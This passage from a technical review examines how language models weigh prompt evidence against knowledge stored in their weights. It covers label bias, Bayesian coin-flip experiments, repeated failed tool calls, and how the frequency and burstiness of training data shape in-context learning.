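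The order of the examples could matter more than how many had each label. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On the factual questions, it repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points too often.

Zhao and colleagues measured the influence of pre-training by having GPT-3 sort texts into 14 topics without any examples. The topics were equally common in the test, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between the frequency of a topic's name and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67. The researchers call this tendency to favor frequent names common token bias. With only 14 names, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The frequencies came from Google Ngrams, a database of word counts in books,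 and not from GPT-3's training data.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the review with "N/A" and records which label the model then prefers. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no opinion. The correction divides by these probabilities:

corrected score = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

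Calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A". A review with a 60% probability of "Positive" then scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the preference measured with "N/A" combines the effects of the examples, their order and the label names, so calibration can remove a bias without showing how much of it came from pre-training.

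The method also uses only the first token of a label, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation", as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Majority label bias has persisted in later models, though the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that it was weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models. In *BiasICL* (2025), positive diagnoses by models that read medical images rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

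### A prior and its strength

Favouring the more frequent label can be reasonable. If the examples are a random sample, three positive reviews out of four suggest that positive reviews are common. Bayes' rule determines how far such evidence should change a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence.

For a coin that may be biased, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). After h heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is

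P(heads) = (α + h) / (α + β + n)

A Beta(7, 3) prior gives heads a probability of 7/10, or 70%. After 4 heads in 20 flips, the probability falls to (7 + 4)/(10 + 20) = 11/30, or about 37%. The prior acts like ten earlier flips with seven heads, so it has a third of the total weight. The strength of a Beta(α, β) prior is α + β, and the stronger the prior, the more slowly the prediction changes with new flips.

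| Prior | Strength | Prediction before any flips | Prediction after 4 heads in 20 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 70% | 22% |
| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 70% | 37% |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 70% | 62% |

If a fifth of the flips are heads, the prediction falls below 50% after about 7 flips with a strength of 10, but only after about 67 with a strength of 100.

In a language model, training frequency would shape the prior and prompt frequency would supply the evidence. This could explain why a second false statement about a capital makes a model abandon more of its memorised answers, although an exact copy of the first statement is hardly new evidence. All three priors in the table give the same first prediction, so a model's first answer can't show how strong its prior is, and finding out requires testing how the answer changes as evidence is added.

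### Stated odds and observed flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They first gave the models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "heads" and "tails". Every model was biased towards heads.

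They then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. The base models, which had only been pre-trained, still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, largely regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, mostly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, size made little difference.

Flips listed in the prompt ("heads, then on tails, then on tails") had more influence. As few as three brought the predictions clearly closer to the coin's true odds, but even with 100 the predictions didn't fully match them.

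To see how the predictions changed from flip to flip, Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 flips in which the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The ordinary Beta formula adapted too slowly to match the models. A version with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 fitted much better:

new α = γ · α + 1 after heads, or γ · α after tails

new β = γ · β + 1 after tails, or γ · β after heads

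The latest flip has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Because α and β also contain the prior, each new flip multiplies the prior's weight by γ too. With γ = 0.88, 20 flips reduce the weight of a Beta(7, 3) prior from 10 to about 0.8. The prior then has only 9% of the total weight, compared with a third in the ordinary formula. After 50 flips, even a prior with a strength of 100 has less than a fifth of the weight of the latest flip.

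Discounting also limits the total weight of the flips to that of 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted flips, however long the list is. The table gives the fitted discount factors and the corresponding limits.

| Model | γ, base version | Limit in flips | γ, instruction-tuned version | Limit in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
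| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

This could explain why 100 flips weren't enough. With γ = 0.88, the prediction depends mostly on the last few flips, so for a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, it would still typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors come from poor priors. This overstates how closely the models with the lowest factors follow Bayes' rule. The instruction-tuned Gemma gives the latest flip 69% of the long-run weight, which is a poor way to estimate the odds of a coin that doesn't change. They also write that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but it did so in only two of the three pairs and raised it in Mistral.

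The coin's odds changed during this test, so some forgetting was sensible. A Bayesian who suspected a change would also discount old flips, and the fit can't distinguish that from a fixed habit of forgetting. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found discount factors below 1 with loaded dice and with numbers scattered around an average, but they too changed the odds or the average halfway through. Sequences with constant odds would test forgetting better.

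The two papers report conflicting results about attention. Gupta and colleagues found practically no relation between how much a model attended to a group of flips and how accurate its estimate was. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past rolls and the distance from their fitted formula, although they write in their introduction that the two are unrelated. They measured this over a single growing sequence, so the correlation may only reflect that both quantities changed as the sequence got longer.

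### Updates that are too small or too large

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on 100 flips of a coin with constant odds. After each flip, the models received a prompt with the totals so far and predicted the next flip by answering A or B. The researchers swapped the meanings of the letters and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one letter.

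The predictions usually moved in the right direction. However, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Samanta and colleagues therefore call the good fit in Gupta and colleagues' experiment "highly circumstantial".

The small updates don't necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues. BayesBench compares every model with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all possible odds as equally likely. After 25 heads in 100 flips, this prior predicts 25.5%. Someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair might start from Beta(50, 50) and predict 37.5%. BayesBench would count that as too small an update, even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

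A Beta prior can't explain the large updates so easily, because its prediction always lies between the prior's average and the observed share of heads. The wording of the task might explain them. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model trained to give its best answer could put nearly all its probability on "heads" without expecting heads every time. Asking for a percentage would help show whether the model expects heads nearly every time or is only giving its best guess.

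Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy also depended on how the flips were split across messages. Its average distance from the Bayesian prediction was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message and 18.2 with all the flips in one message. The prompt included the totals each time, so miscounting alone doesn't explain the differences.

### How much 64 flips are worth

Two predictions can be equal but rest on very different amounts of evidence. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. If that flip is heads, the first prediction rises to 60% and the second only to 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

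They gave nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights either a written-out record of earlier flips or a summary of the counts. Then they added 16 new flips and measured how much the answer depended on each part:

weight = 16 · (influence of the old share of heads / influence of the new share of heads)

The table shows five of the larger models, which had to estimate either the number of heads in the next 100 flips or the probability that the next flip would be heads. For 64 old flips, a Bayesian would have influences of 0.78 and 0.195, which gives a weight of 64 for both the record and the summary. The models gave the record a weight of 20 to 53 and the summary a weight of 9 to 151.

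| Model | Record, next 100 flips | Summary, next 100 flips | Record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A Bayesian would give both questions the same answer, but changing the question cut the weight Qwen3-235B gave the summary by about two thirds. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models could reason before answering, however, they wrote down the counts, added the new flips, and gave 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Their answers followed the total they had written down, even when they had miscounted.

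Li and colleagues also suggest why Gupta and colleagues' models seemed to ignore stated odds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next-word probability of heads closely followed a written-out record of flips but hardly responded to a stated probability. When the researchers asked the model for an estimate instead, its answer followed the stated probability and hardly changed with the record. The model could therefore use the stated odds, but Gupta and colleagues measured only next-word probabilities. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, these probabilities also followed stated odds.

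The two studies conflict more directly over recent flips. Using Gupta and colleagues' wording, Li and colleagues also found that the last 50 flips mattered much more than the first 50. But when they added 16 new flips to the end of a line containing an existing record, the new flips had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's prediction. The same flips did affect it when they began a new line with its own heading. A single discount factor for each model can't describe both results.

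Gupta and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the prior, Samanta and colleagues to the size of the update, and Li and colleagues to how the prompt presents the evidence. The last explanation covers the most cases, since it predicts that studies with different formats will reach different conclusions. Format may matter less for the newest models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

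### Repeating a call that has just failed

Text in a prompt can also make an answer more likely even when that text is evidence against the answer. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied agents, language models that act by writing calls to software tools, for example to look up a contact. When a call fails, most systems add the call and its error message to the prompt so the model can correct the mistake.

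Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights in a simulated office. He compared the probabilities of the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. After one failure, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. When the system always chose the most probable next token, the models produced that exact call in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure.

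He also measured how much each failure changed the logarithm of the failed call's probability, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The first failure added 17.4 nats, or roughly one per token of the call. In the two models that saw the same call fail repeatedly, a second failure added 3.3 nats, which made the call about 28 times as probable. A third added only 0.7, which roughly doubled the probability. The effect of repeating false statements about capitals shrank similarly.

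Most of the increase came from the wording of the call. When a neutral message ("Call recorded.") replaced the error message, 83% of the increase remained. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the call's probability. Replacing the call with a short description of the error lowered the call's log-probability by 13.2 nats.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes the effect of failed attempts on a whole task with two error rates, one for a first attempt and a higher one for when a failed attempt is in the prompt. A task with T steps succeeds with probability (1 − error rate)^T. With five steps, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 14% would cut the success rate from 90% to 47%. According to Gumaan, that paper recommends deleting the failed attempt before trying again. In his trial with Qwen2.5 0.5B, deleting it raised the share of failed calls that were exact repeats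 from 31% to 80%. The model always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt produced the same mistake. Choosing tokens with some randomness would probably reduce the repetition.

All the models were tiny by current standards, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones, so it may be small or absent in leading models. The result also shows that the Bayesian account is flexible enough to fit opposite responses to an error. An agent trying to complete its task should treat the error as evidence against the call, but a program that only continues documents might reasonably predict that a transcript with one failed attempt will contain another.

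### Priors, corpus counts and Bayes' rule

A preference for heads before any flips could come from the frequency of the word "heads", from the fixed order of "heads or tails", or from stories in which coins tend to land on heads, so it can't substitute for a count of the training data. Gupta and colleagues note that some tokenizers split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that the word is rarer, but they didn't count either word. Researchers could count how often a coin lands on each side in Pythia's training data and compare the counts with the models' first predictions. They could then test whether it takes more flips to overturn a preference for an outcome with more training examples, as the prior-and-evidence account would predict if training frequency strengthens the prior.

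Predictions that fit Bayes' rule don't show that a model calculates with it, and Gupta and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. An attention head could produce much the same numbers by spreading its attention evenly over the earlier flips and a few fixed positions at the start of the prompt. The prediction would then be the share of earlier flips that came up heads, shifted towards the model's default by an amount that shrinks as flips accumulate. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), mathematical results show that models trained on artificial data can approximate Bayesian predictions under certain assumptions, but those results don't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

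*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) describes a stricter check. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian gives the next flip and any later flip the same probability of heads. Researchers can let a model generate a few flips and see whether its average prediction stays the same. But passing wouldn't show that the model gives every flip the same weight. A model that discounts old flips by Gupta and colleagues' formula would also pass, because its own flips would push the prediction up and down equally on average.

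Li and colleagues looked for a stored count more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a record of 64 flips, then hid the first 48 from everything that came after the record. The model had processed the last 16 flips with the first 48 in view, so a running count could have remained in its internal state. Hiding the first 48 left only 34% of the record's influence on the prediction and 29% of its weight. This suggests that the model mostly goes back to the flips in the prompt each time it makes a prediction.

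## Models trained from scratch on data with set frequencies

Most of the experiments so far used finished models and counted or estimated how often items appeared in training, so other differences between common and rare items could explain the results. Researchers who train a model from scratch can set how often each item appears in the data. The models are small and the data mostly artificial, but these experiments show directly which training data lead a model to answer from its weights and which lead it to use the prompt.

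### Bursty sequences and skewed classes

Much of this work goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Stephanie Chan and colleagues, 2022). *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task. The data come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. A training sequence shows eight images with their labels, then a ninth image whose label the model has to predict. Each character keeps its label throughout training, so the model can memorize the labels.

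In a bursty sequence, three of the eight images show the same character as the ninth, so the model can also copy the label from them. Three more show a second character, so the model can't just pick the most frequent label. Ordinary text is bursty too, since most documents never mention a particular name but a few mention it many times.

Researchers can also make some characters more common than others across the whole training set. Under a Zipf distribution, a character's probability depends on its frequency rank r:

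P(character at rank r) ∝ 1 / r^α

Burstiness sets how often a character appears within a prompt, while α sets how often it appears in the training data. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and any ten make up 0.6% of the data. The ten most common characters make up about 37% with α = 1 and about 94% with α = 2.

Two kinds of test prompt measure in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. Each prompt shows eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. The test for in-context learning uses four images of each of two characters and randomly labels one character 0 and the other 1. The model never learned these labels for these characters, so it can beat 50% accuracy only by using the prompt. In the test for in-weights learning, none of the eight images shows the same character as the ninth, so the model has to rely on what it stored in its weights during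 training.

According to Chen and colleagues, the 2022 study found that bursty sequences encourage in-context learning and suppress in-weights learning, and that the two coexist best around α = 1. Chen and colleagues' own models, trained on 90% bursty sequences, behaved similarly. With α = 2, the model had high in-weights accuracy but almost no in-context learning. With α = 0, the reverse was true. With α = 1, the model had some of both but excelled at neither, probably because some characters were common enough to memorise while many were too rare, so copying stayed useful.

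### In-context learning can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues found that longer training can undo in-context learning. The model first learned to use the labels in the prompt, then gradually went back to answering from its weights. Later studies found conditions under which in-context learning lasts, although Chen and colleagues say it always fades.

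Singh and colleagues suspected that the two abilities compete for the same parts of the model. Chen and colleagues offer the related explanation that a standard model has to represent both the image and the surrounding examples in one internal state. They built a model that processes the two separately, and it did well on both tests in a range of settings. This suggests that the conflict comes partly from the standard design and can be avoided.

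### How stored pairs weaken the training signal for copying

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked out mathematically how storage interferes with copying. They studied a small model with two attention layers. The model reads pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and has to supply the second token of that pair.

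Each common token is usually followed by a particular partner, as "Alan" might be by "Turing". The model can learn this pair in its weights, or it can learn to copy the partner from the prompt with an induction head. Only copying works when the prompt gives a common token a different partner, as in "Alan Baker". Copying is also the only option for rare tokens, each of which appears in at most one training sequence.

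Training changes the weights more when the prediction is worse. Once the weights alone give "Turing" a probability of 99%, another prompt containing "Alan Turing" has almost nothing left to teach the induction head. The signal for learning to copy then comes only from prompts that the stored pairs can't solve:

signal with storage = [f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v] · signal without storage

Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, and f_v is the share of questions about common tokens in which the partner is unusual. If 10% of questions concern rare tokens and 5% of the others have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.10 + 0.90 · 0.05 = 0.145, so copying gets only 14.5% of the signal it would get without storage. If there are no rare tokens and no unusual partners, copying gets practically no signal. The formula becomes exact as storage of the pairs approaches perfection and the vocabulary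 grows very large.

Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in the prompt, the signal for copying grows about b-fold, as long as irrelevant pairs far outnumber the copies. With three copies, the 14.5% in the example would rise to about 44% if the two effects multiply.

In Musat and colleagues' experiments, the model stored the common pairs first and learned to copy later. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) also reports that the model learned general word-pair statistics quickly and the in-context mechanism more slowly. The formula explains a delay better than it explains fading, because a weaker signal slows the learning of a skill, but the loss of a skill the model already has needs another cause. The theory also treats all common pairs as interchangeable and describes their storage with a single number, so it can't show how the frequency of one pair affects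 when the model stores it.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain fading as a change of strategy. In one of their three tasks, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The training sequences come from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of ball types.

A memorising strategy stores the mix in every training urn and uses the draws to work out which urn they came from. A generalising strategy estimates the mix from the draws alone, using a formula much like the one for coin flips. Suppose every training urn contains either 20% or 70% red balls, and a new urn produces 19 red balls in 20 draws. The memorising strategy predicts 70% red, because that is the closest mix among the training urns. The generalising strategy predicts (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 91%. On the training urns,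 however, memorising usually needs fewer draws to predict well.

Both strategies use the prompt. The memorising strategy makes predictions by combining evidence in the prompt with a stored list of possibilities.

Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training favours strategies that fit the data, but starts with a bias towards simple ones. After N training steps, the balance between the two strategies is

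log-odds of memorising = c · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b)

ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than generalising does, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing each strategy's code and data and measuring the size of the file. They fit only a, b and c to the model's behaviour.

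Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. The first term grows with training until the model switches to memorising, which is the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. More urns delay the switch because they take more space to store and reduce the advantage of memorising. With a = 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity difference and halving ΔL would multiply the training needed before the switch by 16.

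The formula predicted the models' answers well, with an average R² of 0.97 in a regression task and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. But it covers only tasks in which two strategies explain nearly all of the models' answers, and the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how hard something is for a neural network to learn. Doubling the number of urns also halves the number of training sequences in which each one appears, so the delay could come partly from lower training frequency.

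Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a similar task, in which each sequence follows one of K sets of rules for moving between ten states. They found two thresholds for K. Below the first, the model memorised the rules without ever learning the best general strategy. Between the two, it generalised for a while and then memorised. Above the second, it seemed to keep generalising however long training continued, probably because it couldn't store that many sets of rules. The generalising period grew roughly with the inverse square of K's distance to the second threshold, so halving that distance made the period about four times as long.

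Wurgaft and colleagues instead found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, though they accept that the switch could take practically forever. In their experiments, models with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, which agrees with the finding that larger Pythia models gave more memorised answers about capitals. But larger models don't always memorise more. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models with 12 layers were better at in-context learning than models with four, while using a larger image-processing network nearly eliminated in-context learning.

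*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions of training tasks. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme tasks are rare but occasionally occur. The paper's theory predicts that heavy-tailed data help a model identify the right task when test tasks differ from those in training, but make it generalise worse when training data are scarce. Azizian and Hasan report that experiments on simulated random processes support this. The heavy tail describes the numerical settings of the tasks, not how often a word or fact occurs, so the result is only loosely related to rare words.

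### Picking the more common country

Models can also use training frequency as a shortcut when they should be comparing facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears 211.5 million times in the training data of OLMo 2 and Brazil only 67.3 million times.

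They trained models with 163 million weights on text from that data, mixed with a small share of sentences that compared countries correctly. At each saved checkpoint they predicted the model's choices with a formula of this form:

log-odds of the first country = a + b · ln(count₁ / count₂) + c · ln(area₁ / area₂)

A large b means the model picks the country it has seen more often, and a large c means it picks the larger country. The constant a measures the model's preference for the country named first or second in the question. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so this preference can't come from the countries.

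When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models first picked the more common country, most strongly around step 200. They then picked by position, and from about step 2,500 they increasingly gave the correct answer. With 0.01% or less, they never progressed beyond picking by position. With 1%, they went directly from picking the more common country to giving the correct answer.

Chan and colleagues then selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct answer soonest, when the comparison sentences also mentioned countries equally often. This is good evidence that uneven training frequency causes the shortcut, although balancing the mentions also changes what the text is about. Models trained on uneven data were still more accurate late in training when the right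 answer was the more common country.

The comparison sentences had the same wording as the test and covered all the countries, so the small models may have memorised some comparisons. The evidence that the models reasoned in the correct-answer phase is therefore weaker than the evidence that they used a shortcut in the frequency phase.

### Repetition, errors and skew together

Unlike the experiments above, *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) tests a direct conflict between a stored fact and a false statement in the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on short biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The wording of the test never matched the training text.

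In the first version of the data, each document described a person once. The model trained on it learned the facts but couldn't use a biography in the prompt to answer questions about someone new. In the second version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in mixed order. The model could predict a fact's second mention from the first, so training rewarded the use of earlier text. This model learned to use the prompt first and to recall facts later.

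However, when a prompt contradicted a stored fact, this model consistently followed the prompt, even when it would otherwise have given the stored fact with high confidence. This makes sense, because earlier text in its training documents had never been wrong. The researchers therefore replaced some facts in the earlier paragraph with random alternatives. When 1% of facts were wrong, the model still followed the prompt early in training, but shifted towards its stored facts as its recall improved.

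A short calculation shows why so few errors can matter. Suppose a stored answer is right with probability s and the earlier text is wrong with probability p. If mistakes in the two are independent and exactly one of them is right, then

odds that the stored answer is right = (s · p) / [(1 − s) · (1 − p)]

With p = 1% and s = 90%, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the text. They are even at s = 99% and 10 to 1 in favour of the stored answer at s = 99.9%. If the text is never wrong, the odds can never favour the stored answer.

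The errors also led the models to partly lose the ability to use prompts about new people. Kim and colleagues reduced this loss by making the frequencies of the 50,000 people follow a Zipf distribution with α = 1. The table shows how often the models correctly used a prompt about a new person at the end of training.

| Errors in the earlier paragraph | All people equally common | Zipf distribution |
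|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

This fits Musat and colleagues' formula. When everyone appears equally often in the training data, the model eventually stores facts about nearly all of them, and copying adds little. Under a Zipf distribution, many people appear too rarely for the model to store facts about them, so copying remains useful.

With 1% errors and the Zipf distribution, the model came to rely on its stored facts over the prompt for the most common 5% of people, but it kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%. For rare people, it sometimes followed a false prompt even though it could recall the right answer without one. The capital-city experiments showed the same pattern, but here the researchers set the frequencies. The people who appeared more often did not have simpler facts or better-known names, which rules out many of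 the other explanations for the results with real countries.

With the Zipf distribution but no errors, the model's preference for stored answers hardly depended on its confidence in them. With 1% errors, the preference rose by about 33 percentage points between the lowest and highest confidence.

Kim and colleagues controlled training frequency, but not how often the prompt repeated the false fact. A fully crossed design would also state a false birth date once, twice or four times in the prompt, both for people who appear often in the training data and for people who appear rarely.

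### The same fact in training and in the prompt

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compare the two ways of giving a model the same fact. They added invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion weights, rather than training models from scratch. One fact was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked the models some questions about the fact itself and others that required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

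The original model answered 4% of the questions correctly, and 91% when the prompt stated the relevant fact. These figures are from lenient grading, in which an answer counts as correct if it states that fact, even if it doesn't resolve the question. Strict grading requires the right conclusion.

Models trained on one statement in two fixed formats scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on lenient accuracy than on strict accuracy. They could often state the fact but not apply it. Training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, narrowed the gap to 3 to 4 points. Increasing the repetitive training from 24 to 192 steps did not consistently improve accuracy on questions that required using the fact, so more repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. The original model could answer most questions when the prompt stated the fact once.

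The model also became worse at recalling facts in its weights when it learned new ones. After learning 20 facts one after another, the 4-billion-weight model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 with repetitive training and 46% with varied training. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied how they trained the model on one fact and on the ten that followed it. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact.

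| Training of the first fact | Ten later facts, repetitive | Ten later facts, varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well a model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how the researchers trained it on later facts. The variety of that later training may not be the only reason, because repetitive training also changed the weights more.

The model retained some trace of the forgotten facts. When it failed every question about a fact after repetitive training, the original statement still kept a median of 69% of its gain in log-probability. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later.

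Putting a fact back in the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy. After 20 rounds of varied training, the model correctly answered about 46% of the questions that required using the earlier facts when it relied on its weights alone, and 77% when the relevant fact was in the prompt. It had also become somewhat worse at using prompts, as its accuracy on invented facts it had never trained on fell from 83% to 74% when the fact was in the prompt.

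A single exposure during pre-training has a much weaker effect. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models and inserted one 194-token passage into the training data of 24 of them, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models given a normal English passage predicted it better than models given a different one. The difference was about 0.04 nats per token, which made each token about 4% more probable on average and the whole passage at least 1,900 times more probable.

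By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect the difference. For the passage about an invented person, the test could have detected an effect of 0.025 nats, so the original advantage had probably shrunk. For the passage about a real person, the test could reliably detect only effects of 0.079 nats or more. That threshold is larger than the original advantage, so the second result is little evidence for or against forgetting.

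### From small models to large ones

Some of these patterns also appear in larger models trained on ordinary text. Chan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 18 kinds of comparison. At the first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of them, including eight of the nine where the correct answer was the smaller value and the more common name was usually wrong. On country area, the 32B model began answering correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion, while the 1B and 7B models never learned the task. The phases occur in a fairly similar order in these larger models, but their timing depends on model size.

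Kim and colleagues found that Pythia models also learned to use prompts before they learned to recall facts, and later shifted towards stored answers. By the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer in 87% of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5%. Yet in *Memory vs. Context?*, the same model preferred the false capital to the true one in 54% of cases. The two studies used different tests, so the direction of the shift during training is more reliable than either percentage.

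Later training can also reverse the preference. After Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to follow instructions, it gave the stored answer in only 18% of conflicts. In OLMo 7B, the share fell from 55% to 21%. Pre-training frequencies alone are therefore not enough to predict how a finished assistant will respond to a contradiction.

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea by training existing models with 1 to 8 billion weights on tasks such as translation and varying the solved examples in the training prompts. When the examples were random, the models gradually lost the ability to benefit from a closely related example. When the examples were always similar to the question, the models learned less in their weights and became more likely to copy irrelevant answers. A mixture of random and similar examples preserved both abilities, much as a mixture of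 common and rare items did in the small models.

These studies don't show that burstiness or skew in pre-training causes the same behaviour in large models, because none of them changed the pre-training data at that scale. Nadkarni and colleagues edited a short stretch of OLMo 2's training data, and their method could test this with less compute than training from scratch. Researchers could remove repeated mentions of a fact within documents and add the same number of mentions elsewhere to keep its training frequency the same. If the retrained model became worse at using facts in its prompt, the repetition within documents would be the likely cause.
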